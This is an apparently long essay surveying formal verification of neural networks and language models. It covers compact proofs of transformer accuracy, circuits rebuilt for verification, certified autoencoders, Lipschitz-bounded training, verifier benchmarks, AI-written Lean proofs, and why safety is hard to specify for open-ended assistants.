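In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how trained transformers function and used this to look for shorter proofs of their performance. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,000 weights. They trained 151 models from different random starting weights, and the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

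The goal is to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

Shorter proofs depend on the method the models learned. The attention score rises steadily with the size of a number, so each step up multiplies the number's weight by about 3.4, and the head copies the number with the most weight. Because attention takes a weighted average, the numbers other than the largest and the last are most misleading when they are all the same. A proof can therefore cover the input 10, 25, 40, 17 by checking simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 10, 40, 17 and 25, 25, 40, 17. A proof that checks only inputs with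 at most three different numbers takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. A hundred of these avoid looping over every combination of three numbers, and need only 2 to 4 million operations. The best of those they highlight guarantees 70.2 per cent accuracy. Without one trick for adding two uncertain quantities, the guarantee falls to 34.9 per cent, and some strategies guarantee almost nothing. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every case, so the lower guarantees reflect only what the shorter proofs leave out.

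### Why unexplained error makes proofs long

A short proof replaces many of the model's weights with a summary and has to allow for the difference between the two. In these models, the matrix of attention scores for pairs of input numbers closely follows one simple pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next largest component. Replacing the matrix with this pattern therefore causes little error.

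However, the model doesn't store this matrix. It is a product of several smaller ones, and multiplying them takes many operations. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

A simple calculation shows how fast the worst-case limit on such errors can grow. Suppose each neuron in a layer adds up 100 inputs, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern, and each input has an error of about 0.001. The errors mostly cancel, so the sum is typically off by about √100 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.001. A proof based only on the sizes of the weights and errors has to allow for no cancellation, so its limit is 100 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01. After ten such layers, the typical error is still about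 0.001, but the limit has grown ten-billion-fold, to 10 million.

The proof can avoid this by using the actual weights to calculate how the errors cancel, but then it no longer saves any work. If the errors had a known pattern, a short argument might show that they cancel. Gross and colleagues call errors without such a pattern "structureless", and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors instead of worst cases, but these would not be proofs in the usual sense.

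Across the 151 models, the closer the attention matrix was to the single pattern, the higher the accuracy that a proof of a given length could guarantee. The models differed only in their random starting weights, so none had been deliberately trained to match the pattern, but a developer could in principle add a term to the training objective that favours it.

The method has been difficult to scale. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this work and a related project, which uses verifiers to find provable circuits, are still limited to small models. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations of networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains how to build such proofs from an automated tool for finding features, but says that tool alone is unlikely to give a useful bound.

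### A quote-closing circuit rebuilt for proof

Somani (2026) changes the model instead. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* deals with circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that can perform a task when the contributions of all the others are set to zero. Somani tries to prove four properties of a circuit over a stated list of prompts. The main task is to close a quotation with the right mark. The proof covers only the scores for the single and double quotation marks, so it does not show whether the model would prefer some third token.

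- Equivalence: the circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every prompt.
- Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the text inside the quotation, get the same choice.
- Edge necessity: for every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which removing that connection changes the choice.
- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final list shifts by up to a small amount ε.

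Somani first worked with a tiny transformer of about 8,000 weights, and proved all four properties for quotation marks and for a similar task with square and curly brackets, over 128 inputs each. This model used a specially designed normalisation made of straight-line pieces. When Somani trained another copy, the verifier returned "unknown" on robustness for half the inputs, although nobody found a violation. A version without normalisation passed. Removing normalisation also shrank the proof problem, from about 113,000 logical statements per connection to 66,000 for a circuit of the same shape.

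The larger model was the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million weights. Somani trained it with a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax that often outputs exact zeros, and also gave the MLPs a piecewise-linear activation function. Somani then gradually replaced all 25 normalisation layers with fixed scaling over a further 5,000 training steps.

These changes made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.134 for a standard model to 3.197 with the substitutions and 3.206 without normalisation. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 23.0 to 24.7. Removing the final normalisation also made robustness easy to check, because the score for each mark is now a weighted sum of the final numbers. Shifting each number by up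 to ε can therefore reduce one mark's lead over the other by at most ε times the total difference between their two sets of weights. If the lead is larger than that, the shift cannot change the model's choice.

Even so, Somani could not find a small circuit in this model that was always right. Each of three search rounds selected a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it on new ones. The last quotation circuit, with 17 connections, got 511 of 512 new prompts right. The bracket circuits scored 247 and 255 out of 256 in the first two rounds. The third-round bracket circuit got all 512 right but used all 144 of the model's attention heads. The products inside attention also made the circuits too hard for the verifier to encode. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

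### Retraining around the installed program

Somani therefore replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short programs. Each program selects earlier tokens by a fixed rule about their identity and position, without any multiplication. Learned weights still carry the selected information into and out of the head. Installing the programs disturbed the model, so it needed further training, which caused a problem that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed.

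In the tiny model, retraining restored the right answers, but the model no longer depended on the programs. Penalizing it for working without them made each replaced head matter individually, but another head then took over the work. Somani eventually overcame this in the tiny model by repeatedly testing for new ways around the programs. In the larger model, lengthy retraining also produced the right answers on every prompt, but removing both programs changed none of those answers, so a proof about the programs would have established nothing about the model's answers.

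The original model could already bypass both heads before the programs were inserted. With the heads removed, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. Retraining extended this second way of doing the task to the remaining 24.

The solution was to retrain only the weights that carry information through the two program heads. Removing the programs then also removes the effect of every retrained weight, leaving the model exactly as it would have been without retraining. Training therefore can't improve a route that avoids the programs. The retrained model got all 1,280 prompts right, and still got 1,256 right with the programs removed. Retraining raised perplexity from 24.7 to 25.6, which is about 11 per cent above the standard model's.

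One of the two programs then turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, running from the token's initial list to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining program head, and from that head to the scores. The verifier proved all four properties in 67 seconds, with ε = 0.01. Each connection is needed for half the prompts.

The proof covers 1,280 fixed prompts, the same ones that Somani used to choose the programs and retrain the model. Somani acknowledges that a list this short can be checked by running the circuit on every prompt. The verifier mainly adds a proof that the circuit's choices are robust to infinitely many shifts of the final numbers, although most of these shifts correspond to no actual text. Outside the list, the solver found a short artificial input on which the property fails. The proof also covers only the circuit. The whole model was measured,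 not proved, to get the 1,280 prompts right, and it still contains the second route.

Somani's result gives limited support to designing for verifiability. Attempts to prove properties of the original circuits had failed, but they succeeded once a circuit was rebuilt. Unlike certified training, though, the method doesn't use the verifier's bounds to adjust the weights, so it is closer to the redesign of the docking controller.

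### A stand-in trained with the verifier in view

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier's calculations to train a tool for reading the model, rather than the model itself. The tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a network that re-expresses the list of numbers at one layer as a few active features out of many thousands, then approximately rebuilds the original list from them. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A safety auditor might then check whether a request about growing a pathogen activates features such as "cellular biology".

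Such a reading is useful only if the autoencoder follows the model closely. Ladner and Althoff replaced a word in each sentence with a synonym and recorded how the numbers at each layer changed. They drew a box around the recorded values and searched it for the point that most disturbed the features. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the average overlap at these points was equivalent to keeping about 11 of the 20 strongest features. It fell to about 5 when the boxes were drawn around freer rewordings by another language model. A point in the box need not correspond to a real sentence, so these figures may exaggerate how much an attacker could disturb the features by changing words alone.

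To measure how well the autoencoder follows the model, they use the verifier CORA to prove a limit δ on how far any number in the rebuilt list can differ from the original, over the whole box. They then retrain the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer, without changing GPT-2 itself, using a loss that penalises the size of the set of possible errors computed by CORA.

This retraining reduced the certified limit by about 90 per cent. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, an average of 14 per sentence instead of 74, though it reconstructed unaltered sentences slightly less well. The limit was still loose after retraining. Its median was about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, whereas the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres.

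A second experiment, with boxes of fixed size, varied only the autoencoder's training and kept the model, layer and verifier the same. At a radius of 0.1, training on attacks reduced the median limit by 46 per cent, and training on CORA's sets reduced it by 70 per cent. At 0.05, both methods reduced it by about 40 per cent. At 0.01, both almost tripled it. Training the autoencoder to make verification easier therefore helps most when the set of inputs is large, and can make the limit worse when the set is small.

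The features themselves remained unstable. A feature provably stays among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. Only 2 or 3 of the original 20 passed this test after retraining. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changes in 21 per cent of cases when one word is replaced with a synonym. Retraining the autoencoder can't fix this, because an autoencoder that closely follows an unstable model will be unstable too.

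Each guarantee also covers only one layer. The box at that layer comes from paraphrases that Ladner and Althoff ran through the model, so the proof doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box. They would like to connect the layers by proving that everything leaving one box lands inside the next, but at layer 6 the current boxes are about five times too small. Later layers are harder because the autoencoders follow the model less closely there. The same calculation can handle larger models, and Ladner and Althoff also used it to obtain limits for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.2 billion weights, one layer at a time.

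In control terms, the autoencoder is closer to a certificate than to a controller, so an auditor who isn't allowed to alter the model could still train a better autoencoder for it. Even an accurate autoencoder could lack a feature for something that matters.

### Fewer connections

If unexplained errors build up because each neuron adds many inputs, giving each neuron fewer inputs is one remedy. In the calculation above, 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1 made the limit grow tenfold per layer while the typical error stayed the same. With 4 inputs and weights of size 0.5, the typical error still stays the same, but the limit only doubles per layer. After ten layers, the limit has grown about a thousandfold instead of ten-billion-fold.

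Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with very few connections for a different reason, to make them easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained on Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

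One circuit uses nine connections to close quotations. An early MLP detects a quotation mark and its kind, and a later attention head copies the kind to the end of the quotation. Somani's three-connection circuit has the same general design but treats each whole MLP or attention head as a single part.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with experiments rather than formal proofs. When they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model still did the task, and when they froze only the circuit, it largely failed. They also used their understanding of one circuit to predict an error. To decide whether a list of lists needs two closing brackets, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list the average becomes too small, and the model closes only one bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. So no one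 could prove that these models close nested lists correctly at every length.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. This might help in writing short proofs. Another approach constrains the architecture so that the trained model can be converted into readable code, but *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) finds that such code can get most tokens right and still be an incorrect program.

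The main obstacle to using weight-sparse models is the computation they require. According to Gao and colleagues, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between them, and studying the sparse model in place of the ordinary one. Any proof would then be about the sparse substitute rather than the ordinary model, as with the autoencoder.

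### Limits on sensitivity

A model can also have a guarantee built into its weights. A function has a Lipschitz bound of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. With a bound of 10, shifting the input by 0.01 shifts the output by at most 0.1. Ordinary attention has no such bound over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) change the architecture so that a bound exists and limit its size throughout training.

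Newhouse and colleagues remove layer normalisation, scale down the attention scores and change how layers combine. A standard transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a layer that copied its input would double it, and ten such layers would multiply it by 1,024. Their model instead takes a weighted average of input and output, which keeps the bound at 1 if the layer's own bound is 1. After every training step, they limit how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. The bound for the whole model then follows from these limits by arithmetic and holds for every input, without a separate verifier.

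This worked well for a model with 2 million weights trained on Shakespeare. The model had a bound below 2 and predicted 60 per cent of tokens correctly. Its loss was lower than a standard model's, though the standard model may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much less encouraging for models with 145 million weights trained on text from the internet.

| Greatest stretch allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
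|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model | none | 39.4% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is true but useless, since it allows a tiny change in the input to have any effect we could observe. The model behaves far better than the bound suggests. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. As with the compact proofs, the bound multiplies the limits of successive layers, which assumes that every layer reaches its worst case at the same time. Newhouse and colleagues point out that tighter ways of calculating such bounds exist, so their simple method may account for some of the gap between the bound and the model's measured behavior.

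Even a small bound would be less informative for text than for images. Every pixel can change slightly, but replacing a word swaps one list of numbers for a different one. The bound limits the change in output only in proportion to the distance between the two lists, so two words whose lists are far apart can still lead to very different outputs.

### What the proofs are about

The four studies with formal guarantees differ most in what each guarantee is about.

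| Study | Object of the guarantee | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Complete one-layer models, as trained | All sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63 | A minimum accuracy |
| Somani | Rebuilt circuit in a GPT-2-sized model | 1,280 listed prompts | The right choice between two quotation marks, and three related properties |
| Ladner and Althoff | Retrained stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 | A box around recorded paraphrases of a sentence | A maximum rebuilding error |
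| Newhouse and colleagues | Complete model with 145 million weights, trained under limits | All inputs | A maximum sensitivity |

Only Gross and colleagues prove that a complete, unmodified model does its task well, and their models have about 8,000 weights. At the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by 2026 standards, guaranteeing behaviour required rebuilding a circuit and limiting the guarantee to a list of prompts. When the guarantee covers a complete model of that size on every input, either the model predicts poorly or the guaranteed number is meaningless.

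Two results still give some support to the argument's second premise, that the success isn't peculiar to control. Removing normalisation made a transformer circuit easier to verify, and training on a verifier's sets tightened the bounds on an autoencoder. But these gains came one part at a time, and each part needed its own specification. Somani's bracket task requires the same basic steps as the quotation task, with different characters, but there is still no proof for it in the GPT-2-sized model.

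## Whether stronger provers could make later auditing enough

Rebuilding a language model to make it easier to prove things about has so far been slow, and OpenAI's sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones. Developers could instead train models only for performance and rely on better verifiers and AI mathematicians to find the proofs afterwards. They would keep the accuracy that is lost when models are trained for proof, and could also audit models that already exist. If this works, it would not follow from certified neural control that general AI should be designed for verifiability, even if the argument's premises about control are right.

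### What better verifiers have done with unchanged networks

ACAS Xu is a good precedent for the auditor. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls it the field's oldest benchmark. It consists of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. Faster computers explain part of the gain, but nobody had to retrain the networks.

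The contest also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which attacks each network and then computes bounds without splitting the problem. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on a network that recognises digits. Its method proved for 69 of 100 images that the network's label would stay the same despite rounding errors in one layer's weights, of about the size that 8-bit storage causes. An older method proved this for 13. A better verifier also helped in the pendulum experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues, where it enlarged the certified region far more than retraining the controller did.

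Large networks are not always hard to verify. The largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable, while others allow every pixel to change. The small vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues recorded ten errors by ACT on other benchmarks. A false proof on the transformers would probably go unnoticed, because the proposers had removed the problems with known counterexamples.

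Larger networks also need more memory than one graphics processor has. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided the work between two processors. This cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. However, the method falls back on interval bounds in deeper networks. The bounds were practically unchanged with two layers but off by almost 800 with six.

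A second method divides only the stored weights between processors, and each processor reassembles them one layer at a time. The bounds stay the same, and peak memory falls by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. The method saves no memory once branch-and-bound begins, because the adjustable slopes of the bounds then take up most of it. In one digit-recognition network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory but not speed, and they leave splitting the search between processors to future work.

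Dividing the search among more processors would help, but only a little in the worst case. If every unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as many processors can handle about ten more unstable neurons in the same time. For large networks, Tumlin and colleagues therefore also offer a method that runs the network on samples. This method gives only a probabilistic guarantee and can miss rare failures.

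### Proofs written by AI agents

An AI mathematician might avoid this search by finding a better argument. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a complete proof in 24 days. The proof has 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. Anthropic used dozens of agents in the same way to write a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines, in 11 days.

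In both projects, the agents mostly followed proofs that people had already found. The Fermat proof follows a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports an issue in one published argument, which the formalized proof avoids by taking another route. But AI can also find new proofs. Anthropic contrasts its Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

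An auditor wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because Lean checks it. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean has had a soundness bug and recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Anthropic also used a separate program to confirm that its agents had proved the standard statement of Fermat's theorem and not an easier one.

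These successes don't carry over directly to neural networks. In slides for a talk, Daggitt (2026) explains that proving a property of a network inside a proof assistant such as Lean fails in practice, because even writing the network down there may crash the assistant. VGG-16 alone has about three weights for every line of the classification proof.

AI agents could avoid this by proving once that a verifier's code is correct, then running it outside the proof assistant. This would remove many of the bugs that make verifiers unreliable, but it wouldn't shorten the calculation for each network.

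### Hard to find or long

A proof can be out of reach because nobody has found it or because it is too long to write down or check. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, yet Wiles's proof has only 129 pages. Better provers help greatly when a proof is short enough to check but hard to find.

Suppose a computer fills a table with a million random whole numbers between 1 and a trillion, and none of them is 7. The claim that the table contains no 7 is simple, but proving it requires checking all million entries. Even a perfect mathematician could not shorten the proof, because any unchecked entry could be a 7. If the computer had instead filled the table by doubling whole numbers, the proof would take one line, because every entry would be even and 7 is odd.

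A trained network lies between these two tables. It has far fewer weights than possible inputs, so its outputs can't all be independent, and a proof can use any regularities in the weights. But the property may also depend on thousands of small errors that happen to cancel, like the "structureless" errors that Gross and colleagues describe.

ReluSplitter's altered networks are examples of how a short argument can be hidden. Each computes the same function as a simpler network, so a prover that recognised the rewriting could undo it and prove the simpler version. In the 2026 contest, the two best tools settled all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, while PyRAT settled 94. The tools were given extra time on the altered networks, but no one had to retrain the networks.

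For ordinary image classifiers, nobody knows which case applies. Verifiers have proved almost nothing about some adversarially trained networks, which may mean that the proofs are long or that the verifiers search for the wrong kind of proof. Showing that no short proof exists is usually very difficult, so these failures don't establish which explanation is correct.

### What NP-completeness implies

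Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the problem was proved NP-complete in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For networks, the question is whether some input violates the specification, and the evidence is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

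The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false meets them all. With true as 1 and false as 0, a single neuron can test this condition by computing ReLU(c − a − b). The result is 1 when c is true and both a and b are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the outputs of one such neuron for each condition gives the number of broken conditions. A few more neurons rule out fractional inputs, so that the total can be zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

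The contest's networks that encode logical formulas use a translation of this kind. The largest have 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Four tools settled all 100 networks correctly, which is possible because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy instances. NP-completeness describes how the time grows over all possible networks, including ones that nobody would train, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify.

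One counterexample proves that a network violates its specification, but there is no equally simple evidence that a network satisfies it. Most complexity theorists believe that for some NP problems, "no" answers do not always have short proofs. If they are right, then in any proof system whose proofs are quick to check, some networks satisfy their specification but have no proof of reasonable length. A more intelligent prover would not help with those networks. Whether training produces them is an empirical question that worst-case theory leaves open.

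### Networks that fail the audit

No prover can prove a false property, and a network often lacks properties it wasn't trained to have. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network can't learn robustness from data alone, because robustness concerns inputs that aren't in the data.

One contest benchmark uses two small networks that classify sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, represented the versions as points, and drew a box around them. The network must give every point in the box the same label. Two tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. A stronger prover could not have settled any more of them, and the networks still failed on 61 per cent of the boxes, despite adversarial training on boxes of this kind. Some of the failures may be at points that match no real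 sentence, but the specification as written is still false for those boxes.

The binary-weight networks that recognise traffic signs did worse. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, so at most nine could be true. Across the main track, 37 per cent of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled had counterexamples. Proposers choose their problems partly to test the tools, so this percentage is not an estimate for networks in general.

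An auditor can respond to a counterexample by rejecting the network or restricting where people use it. Retraining the network on the counterexample and verifying it again goes beyond auditing, because it changes the network so that a proof can succeed. Auditing alone is therefore enough only where ordinary training already produces the property, or where developers can train many networks and keep one that passes.

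### The same provers in a designer's hands

Stronger provers also make it easier to design networks for proof. Unlike a mathematician trying to prove Fermat's theorem, an engineer whose proof fails can change the network. AI agents could try thousands of forms for a Lyapunov function, or replace one layer after another and measure how much each replacement shortens the proof and reduces accuracy. Somani and the docking controller's designers made such changes by hand.

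Splitting a proof into parts also helps strong provers. The agents in Anthropic's project at first lost track of its state and stopped working together well. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a system that mapped the theorems still to prove and separated each statement from its proof. A learned system built from parts with exact specifications would give agents a similar map from the start. If the network is already finished, an auditor has to find a workable way to divide it, and there may not be one.

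Designers need better provers even when they train systems for proof. The contest's benchmark of classifiers trained this way contains 60 problems, many of which the proposers chose because they were slow to verify. The best tool settled 38 of them. Better provers would also let developers keep some of the accuracy they now give up for proof, so they could shrink the advantage of designing for proof without removing it.

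### Results that would favour each strategy

A fair test would fix a set of networks not trained for proof and try each new generation of verifiers on them. Ladner and colleagues already suggest adding benchmarks to the contest that track progress from year to year. Good candidates would be adversarially trained photograph classifiers that withstand strong attacks on most images but that current verifiers can prove almost nothing about. If later verifiers could prove robustness on most of those images with a reasonable amount of computation, there would be much less reason to train such classifiers for proof. If that share stayed low while proofs for specially trained networks kept getting faster and the accuracy gap kept closing, the case for designing for proof would be stronger.

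Small transformers allow a more direct test of whether short arguments exist but have not been found, or do not exist. For the models that pick the largest of four numbers, the best of the shorter proofs guarantees about 95 per cent accuracy, although the models are almost always right. AI agents could try many thousands of new proof strategies on the same frozen models. If they found a proof of similar length that guaranteed more than 99 per cent, that would support auditing, since it would show that Gross and colleagues had missed a good argument. If they made little progress, researchers could retrain the models with a loss term that favours the simple attention pattern, and see whether equally short proofs then guarantee higher accuracy without the models themselves becoming less accurate.

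## What would have to be proved about an open-ended model

Even the strongest prover needs an exact statement to prove. In control, the statement is that the Lyapunov function V must fall at every step, for every state in a box. Nobody has written a comparable statement for a general assistant, such as a language model that answers questions, sends email and makes payments. Its developers would need a property worth proving, a set of inputs that a proof can cover, and a way to extend a claim about one step to a task that lasts for days.

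### Why "never gives harmful advice" is not yet a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety often depends on the effects of a system's outputs, not only on the outputs themselves. One of its examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The same advice, "Take two tablets", may cure one user and harm another who has an allergy. A proof would therefore need a detailed world model that includes the user.

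A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. This removes the user from the specification, but verifying it requires a reliable way to identify the model's beliefs from its weights, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult for opaque models.

"Harm" has no agreed formal definition either. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who surveyed attempts to define it and found "a mess". They propose that, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default level, when a different action could have led to a better one.

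They apply it to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert him and steers into a safety fence, which injures him far less than a collision would have. Suppose we score Bob's outcomes as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.6 for the fence and 0.1 for the collision. With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob if, as he claims, he would have escaped unhurt after an alert. With a default of 0.5, it didn't harm him, whatever he might have done.

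Beckers and colleagues regard this dependence on the default as an advantage, because people disagree about such cases. But someone has to fix the default before a verifier can begin a proof. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) offers a rival definition and objects that the one from Beckers and colleagues counts some harmless actions as harmful. An assistant could therefore be proved to cause no harm under one definition and still cause harm under the other.

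### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the table are for an assistant that handles email and payments.

| Level | Form of the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer states no requirement |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Raters read transcripts and flag worrying ones |
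| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A second language model applies the rule "do not mislead the user" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Payments to any one recipient never exceed $500 a day |
| 4 | Formal rules that use learned concepts | No message that a trained classifier marks as containing personal data goes to an unapproved address |
| 5 | Formal rules composed of parts that AI writes and people audit | An audited set of rules for every tool the assistant can use |
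| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | No action harms anyone, under a stated definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | None exists |

The Lyapunov condition belongs at level 3, and controller designers routinely write specifications of this kind. What people most want from an assistant seems to need level 6. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to manage with a lower level.

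One approach is to require a conservative condition, which is enough for safety but stricter than necessary. For example, an AI system might be required to have no incentive to influence the outside world. That would prevent a great deal of harm, but it would also rule out most of the tasks for which people would let an assistant send email.

Another approach is to specify the whole system but not its parts. Engineers can define a collision from the positions of the car and the pedestrian, so the network that processes the camera images needs no specification of its own. This avoids having to write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", which nobody can do. The approach works for an assistant when the result is measurable, like a bank balance, but helps less when the result is a user's health or state of mind.

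Learned concepts, as at level 4, carry the classifier's errors, and training a system against them can lead it to exploit those errors, an instance of Goodhart's law. Learning people's preferences from data is also difficult because even unlimited data usually fits more than one account of what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues do ask that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to push the measure further eventually ends, as it would not with an unbounded reward.

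They also recommend starting with narrow tasks that need no theory of harm. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that provably works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

### Turning intent into a formal statement

AI could help write the specifications. The most developed work on this concerns computer programs. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could become 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if the user wants every repeated number gone, 1, 3, 4. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different results and checks proposed results with the user. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

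According to Lahiri, the main obstacle is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A language model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that occur in both lists, with none repeated. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check exposed the gap by altering correct results and testing whether the specification rejected the altered ones.

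That check needs examples of correct results, and TiCoder needs a user who can recognise one. Someone who asks for a list without duplicates can do so at a glance, but someone who asks for medical advice usually lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. Lahiri's evidence also comes mostly from small, self-contained programs, and Lahiri leaves open what such a condition would mean for a machine learning pipeline.

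### The number of prompts

Even if somebody found a good specification, a proof would still have to cover the inputs, which for a language model are sequences of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to try them all, and each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000.

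Choosing prompts more cleverly doesn't help a verifier that can only query the model. Suppose it has tried every prompt but one and found no violation. A second model could give the same answers to all those prompts and a forbidden answer to the last. The verifier would have the same evidence for both models, so it must give them the same verdict. A sound verifier therefore can't report that the property holds, because that would be false of the second model. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any sound query-only verifier needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs.

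Agents are no easier to verify. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct an agent that passes through every possible full context in a single run. If the context holds 20 entries, each 0 or 1, a verifier that only queries must check 1,048,595 contexts to be right about every agent.

The bound assumes that the verifier has no information about how the model works and that any sequence of tokens is allowed. If either assumption is dropped, the verifier may not need to check every input separately. A verifier that uses the weights can check many inputs with one calculation, as certified bounds do for a box of images. The compact proofs about transformers that pick the largest of four numbers also used the weights to avoid checking every input.

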